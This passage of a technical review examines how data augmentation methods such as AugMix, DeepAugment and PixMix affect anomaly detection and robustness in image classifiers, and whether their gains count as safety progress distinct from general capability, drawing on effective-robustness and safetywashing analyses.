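Only AugMix beat the baseline, and its lead is too small to mean much, because even networks with negligible adversarial training differed from the baseline by up to 0.7 points. The losses from DeepAugment and the shorter PixMix training were also small. CutMix clearly harmed detection, although it raised clean accuracy.

PixMix's result here seems to contradict its original paper, but the two evaluations used different detectors and anomalies. In the OpenOOD results, PixMix gained slightly on far anomalies with the confidence detector but lost 3.6 points with ASH, so an average over 21 detectors can show a loss even when one of them improves. PixMix also improved clean calibration in the same study, so better calibration did not guarantee better detection.

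### How the detector changes the result

The choice of detector matters because detectors use different information from the network. Some use only the final outputs, while others measure distances between images in a hidden layer or compare patterns across several layers.

Krumpl and colleagues split the variation in AUROC among the network, the detector, the group of anomalies, and their combinations. The group of anomalies explained 34% of the variation, mainly because near anomalies are hard for every detector. The combination of network and detector explained 21%, more than the network alone (10%) or the detector alone (7%).

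A pairing effect means no single ranking of networks holds for every detector. Suppose network A scores 90% with one detector and 80% with another, while network B scores 80% with the first and 90% with the second. Both networks and both detectors average 85%, but the good pairings score ten points higher than the bad ones. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near anomalies, the share explained by pairing rose to about a third.

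They examined why Mixup and CutMix work badly with some detectors. Both methods compress the network's internal features, which makes normal and anomalous images harder to separate by the size of the outputs. ReAct, a detector that limits unusually large hidden values, relies on patterns typical of ordinary training. With photographs of plants and animals as anomalies, its false positive rate rose from 16.8% on the baseline to 40.5% with Mixup and 58.5% with CutMix. (This rate is the share of one kind of image that the detector gets wrong when its threshold is set to get 95% of the other kind right.)

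Detectors based on distances or broader feature statistics were more stable. For example, GRAM, which compares relationships between features in several layers, had an average AUROC over the 56 networks only 1.7 points below its result on the baseline. The feature analysis did not include AugMix, DeepAugment or PixMix, so it doesn't show whether compressed features also explain their smaller losses.

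The confidence detector had an average AUROC of 90.7% when the normal images were ones the network classified correctly, but only 67.7% when they were ones it misclassified. The detector often flags difficult normal images as anomalies, so augmentation that helps the network classify more corrupted images correctly may reduce false alarms on those images. GRAM had nearly the same AUROC, about 89.7%, on both kinds of normal image, so it would have less to gain.

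Krumpl and colleagues restricted their main study to ResNet-50, but they also found in a smaller test with four vision transformers that higher accuracy did not lead to better detection. They recommend using stable detectors such as GRAM for networks with strong regularisation, or testing each detector separately on the network that will use it.

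## Can robustness be separated from general model quality?

AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix often made networks more accurate on both clean and corrupted images. If the added robustness came only from the networks being better overall, ordinary progress in accuracy would eventually produce it without these methods. Most of the robustness gain on ImageNet-C is beyond what clean accuracy predicts, but on some other tests clean accuracy predicts all of it.

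### Safety research and capabilities

The question matters in AI safety because some researchers want safety work to improve safety more than it improves general capabilities, meaning overall performance across tasks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this differential safety progress and argue that a safety problem that shrinks as models become more capable needs less attention from safety researchers than one that persists. Greater capability can make other risks worse. In their tests, for example, more capable language models knew more that could help someone build a biological weapon.

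*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) comes close to this criterion but doesn't state it as a rule. It defines safety research as research that makes adopting machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme events. It focuses on problems that greater capabilities could make worse, or that are likely to become harder within the decade for other reasons. It includes robustness because companies have reasons to make systems partly robust but little reason to prepare them for events outside past experience. It suggests new data augmentation as one source of unusual training examples.

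Ren and colleagues cite AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix as examples of differential progress because these methods markedly improved robustness without necessarily raising general capabilities. In the *PixMix* paper, Hendrycks and colleagues claim instead that the method improves many safety measures at once, as well as accuracy, which doesn't imply that safety improves more than accuracy does.

The evidence that PixMix brings broad improvement is uneven. One measure is error under adversarial attack, in which an attacker changes pixels slightly to cause mistakes. PixMix lowered this error from about 97% to 93% on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet the same attack left every tested method with zero accuracy. In a re-test with another type of attack, Yoo and Yoon found that PixMix lowered the error on both CIFAR datasets but raised it by 5.7 points on Tiny ImageNet.

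### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to separate robustness from clean accuracy. Suppose one network scores 80% on clean images and 75% on shifted images, which differ from the training data in some way, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second network is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points under the shift and the first loses only 5.

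To find out what loss is normal, they plotted the shifted accuracy of 78 ordinary ImageNet networks against their clean accuracy and fitted a line. Effective robustness is a network's height above that line:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\bigr)$$

Here β is the accuracy on shifted data that the line predicts from the clean accuracy. The line was fitted after converting each accuracy $p$ to $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and makes the relation straighter.

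The ImageNet-R results in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, provide a simplified example, using a straight line through only two ordinary networks. The larger ResNet-152 is 1.1 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on photographs of the 200 classes and 5.2 points more accurate on renditions, so the line predicts a gain of about 4.7 points on renditions for every point on photographs. AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs by 0.8 points, so its predicted rendition accuracy is ResNet-50's 36.1% plus 0.8 × 4.7 points, or 39.9%. Its actual accuracy was 41.1%, which gives an effective robustness of 1.2 points.

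| Network | Photographs | Renditions | Predicted for renditions | Effective robustness | Gain on renditions over ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 36.1% | 0 | |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 41.3% | 0 | 5.2 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | 39.9% | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 4.2 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-50, both | 92.0% | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 10.7 |
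| ResNet-50, style transfer | 91.1% | 41.5% | 31.4% | 10.1 | 5.4 |

ResNet-152 and AugMix raised rendition accuracy by about the same amount, and higher accuracy on photographs explains most of AugMix's gain. The remaining 1.2 points could be ordinary variation, since a plain ResNeXt-101 falls 1.6 points below the line that predicts rendition accuracy from photograph accuracy. DeepAugment combined with AugMix scores well above that line. Taori and colleagues, using their full set of networks, also found this combination above the predicted accuracy, by 11.2 points.

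A weakness of effective robustness is that a network can score higher partly by losing accuracy on photographs, because that loss lowers its predicted accuracy on renditions. DeepAugment was more accurate than style transfer on both photographs and renditions, yet its effective robustness was less than half as high.

Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, which is the gain in shifted accuracy over the same network without the intervention (the last column). They consider an intervention useful only if both measures are positive. Adversarially trained networks often failed this test. On video frames, where a network had to classify every frame in a short stretch correctly, their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50.

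### The dispute over natural changes

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks, including many trained for robustness, on both synthetic and natural distribution shifts. Among ordinary networks, clean accuracy explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet, both of which consist of newly collected photographs.

Several robustness methods scored well above the line on synthetic corruptions, but few did on natural changes. The correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24 among networks with special training or extra data. Some networks trained on far more data did better on ImageNetV2, but by only one or two points, and a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line. Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to synthetic corruptions does not imply robustness to natural changes,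 though particular corruptions might still predict particular natural changes even if an average over many corruptions does not.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* was partly a reply to an early version of this work. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that DeepAugment with AugMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by about 19 points while its clean accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that clean accuracy does not determine accuracy under distribution shift.

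The ImageNet-C result is consistent with the findings of Taori and colleagues, who had also found effective robustness on synthetic corruptions. The results on ImageNet-R and real blurry photographs are the better reply to them, because those images are natural. In the updated version of their paper, Taori and colleagues accepted that the combination has substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-R. They also found that extra training data could do more there, giving up to 29.1 points of effective robustness. The two groups agree on the main ImageNet-R result and differ mostly on how far to generalise from it.

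Hendrycks and colleagues' own figures show why generalising is difficult. The next table repeats the two-network calculation for four of their tests, always with ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 as the ordinary networks. It gives the improvement beyond what the line predicts:

| Test | AugMix | DeepAugment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (points of mCE) | 6.7 | 14.3 | 24.1 |
| Real blurry photographs (points of error) | 1.5 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
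| ImageNet-R (points of accuracy) | 1.2 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| DeepFashion Remixed (points of average precision) | −0.1 | −0.6 | not tested |

The rows use different scales, so only their signs and rough sizes can be compared. The same methods have a large effect beyond the line on ImageNet-C but none on DeepFashion Remixed, the clothing test. Whether robustness can be separated from general model quality therefore depends on both the method and the type of change.

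### When the line holds

The line describes a particular group of networks on a particular test, and it can bend or move. It bends sharply on ImageNet-A, which includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional point of clean accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A single straight line would therefore give misleading values for effective robustness.

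Changing the kind of training data can also move networks off the line, although changing the amount may not. Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet, which reduced accuracy on both clean images and ImageNetV2 but left the networks on the same line. By contrast, when Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced some of CLIP's training photographs with renditions, accuracy on renditions nearly doubled while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. A model can thus be far above a line fitted to other models because it was trained on the relevant kind of image, without any special robustness method.

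Later results with augmentation are just as mixed. Yoo and Yoon (2025) tested networks on PACS and OfficeHome, two datasets that show the same classes in several styles, such as photographs and artworks. Each network had to classify images in a style missing from its training data. AugMix raised accuracy by 2.3 points on PACS and 0.3 on OfficeHome. PixMix lowered it by 0.3 and 4.5 points, and DeepAugment lowered it by 15.4 and 23.5. Both methods that lowered accuracy here had improved it on ImageNet-C in the same study.

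### Measuring correlation with capabilities

Ren and colleagues asked a related question about benchmarks. If more capable models almost always score higher on a safety benchmark, a developer could present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing. For language models, they checked for this in three steps:

1. Test 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities, and rescale the results so that each benchmark has the same average and spread.
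2. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results on which the models differ most. This sum is a model's capabilities score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and one near zero means that they are unrelated.

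For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capabilities score. They tested calibration on 44 ordinary networks and robustness on 63 adversarially trained ones. They reversed measures where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model:

| Measure | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| RMS calibration error | 15.2% |
| Brier score | 98.5% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
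| Accuracy under adversarial attack | −41.8% |

Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. By that standard, RMS calibration error measures something distinct from accuracy, but the Brier score does not, because it also rewards accuracy. In the version that uses only the top prediction, a perfectly calibrated network scores 0.09 if it is always 90% confident and 0.21 if it is always 70% confident (lower is better). The results for language models were almost the same, with correlations of 20.1% for RMS calibration error and 95.5% for the Brier score.

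The low correlation for RMS error supports treating calibration on clean images as a separate property. It is weaker evidence for treating calibration on corrupted images that way, because the lower error rates of AugMix and PixMix on those images could explain much of their improvement in calibration.

The robustness results don't answer this question for augmentation either. AugMix and DeepAugment barely helped on ImageNet-A, and Ren and colleagues' main results do not include ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R. The negative correlation for adversarial attacks comes from networks that were all adversarially trained. It might not hold for ordinary networks, because such attacks defeat most of them completely.

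### Why a correlation can't judge a method

A correlation across models shows only whether better networks tend to be more robust. To find out whether a particular method makes a network robust by making it better, researchers need to train the same network with and without the method.

In the results of *The Many Faces of Robustness*, three ordinary networks (ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-101) rank in the same order on clean accuracy and on ImageNet-C, a rank correlation of 100%. The correlation is only about 23% among six versions of ResNet-50, one trained without special augmentation and the others with speckle noise, style transfer, AugMix, DeepAugment, or AugMix and DeepAugment together. Both samples are tiny, but they show that ImageNet-C can appear to measure general quality in one group of networks and a distinct property in another.

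This also explains how Ren and colleagues can warn about robustness benchmarks and still cite the three augmentation methods as differential progress. They accept that even the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare methods on a single network. They doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons, because people are tempted to raise their scores on a popular benchmark by using a larger or better network. Corruption research began with measures that controlled for general performance, but later work moved away from them. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend benchmarks with this control built in, and ask the creators of new safety benchmarks to report how strongly those benchmarks correlate with capabilities.

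Using the same network is not enough if the length of training differs, as it probably did for the ImageNet networks in *PixMix*.

### Whether robustness and accuracy have the same cause

Yoo and Yoon's flat-minima theory suggests that robustness and clean accuracy could be hard to separate, because researchers also associate flat minima with better accuracy on new images in general. If flatness were the whole explanation, methods that produce flatter minima should improve both.

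The study's own comparison of AugMix with RandAugment is evidence against this:

| Dataset and measure | RandAugment | AugMix |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, gain in clean accuracy (points) | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10, sharpness of the minimum | 7.32 | 7.42 |
| CIFAR-10-C, error | 19.7% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100, gain in clean accuracy (points) | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| CIFAR-100, sharpness of the minimum | 7.95 | 8.35 |
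| CIFAR-100-C, error | 46.6% | 42.6% |

RandAugment's minima were slightly flatter than AugMix's on both datasets, and the study's other two flatness measures gave the same ranking. RandAugment also matched or beat AugMix on clean images, but AugMix's error rate on corrupted images was about 4 points lower. Flatness may contribute to robustness, but AugMix's advantage must come from something else, such as training images that look more like the test corruptions.

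### Whether a clean gain counts against a method

The differential criterion gives odd results if it is read strictly, so that any gain in clean accuracy counts against a method as safety research. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered mCE by 23.1 points on ResNet-50 and 22.2 points on ResNeXt-101, but it slightly raised clean error on ResNet-50 and slightly lowered it on ResNeXt-101. Under the strict reading, the method would be acceptable on ResNet-50 but not on ResNeXt-101, although it improved robustness by nearly the same amount on both. Style transfer would also rank above AugMix because it makes networks worse on ordinary photographs.

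A developer interested only in capabilities would also gain little from PixMix, since Cutout and AutoAugment lowered clean error on ImageNet at least as much as PixMix did.

A more reasonable test is whether robustness improves by more than the clean gain predicts. In the *Many Faces* figures, going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 lowered mCE by about 3.4 points for each point of clean error. The next table applies this rate to the ImageNet results in *PixMix*:

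| Method | Fall in clean error (points) | Fall in mCE (points) | Fall predicted from clean error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.4 | −3.1 |
| CutMix | 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 | −3.0 |
| AutoAugment | 1.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 | −0.6 |
| Mixup | 1.2 | 5.5 | 4.0 | +1.5 |
| AugMix without its loss | 1.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 | +3.5 |
| PixMix | 1.3 | 12.4 | 4.4 | +8.0 |
| Stylised images | −1.5 | 7.3 | −5.0 | +12.3 |

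The rate comes from another study with a slightly different baseline, so differences of a point or two mean little. AutoAugment improved robustness about as much as its gain in clean accuracy would predict. PixMix improved it by nearly three times the predicted amount, so its small clean gain explains only about a third of its improvement on ImageNet-C. By this test, PixMix's improvement on corruptions counts as differential progress, but we can't say the same of anomaly detection, where its effect varies with the detector and even with the choice of anomalies.

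This conclusion assumes that clean accuracy is a good measure of capability. Ren and colleagues mention the opposing argument that self-driving cars are not widespread because they are not robust enough, so better robustness would be a gain in capability. They list this among intuitive arguments that they consider unreliable, but a correlation can't refute it, because the disagreement is about what counts as a capability. A company that sells cameras for use in fog, for example, would count accuracy in fog as one.

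Others care less about whether a method raises clean accuracy than about whether it lowers it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue in *PixMix* that practitioners may refuse methods that markedly reduce performance under ideal conditions. In a broader version of this argument, Hendrycks and colleagues warn in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that competition may push companies to take shortcuts on safety, and part of their proposed strategy is to make safety methods easier to adopt. On this view, a small gain in clean accuracy helps even someone who cares only about safety, because it removes a reason not to use the method.

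The argument is plausible but untested, because none of these studies measured adoption. It clearly counts against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, whose clean error of 46.2% was almost twice the baseline's. It supports using AugMix and PixMix, which rarely reduced clean accuracy by much, and DeepAugment on ImageNet but not on shopfronts. Lower clean accuracy is also only one of the drawbacks, since AugMix's consistency loss adds a lot of computation to training.
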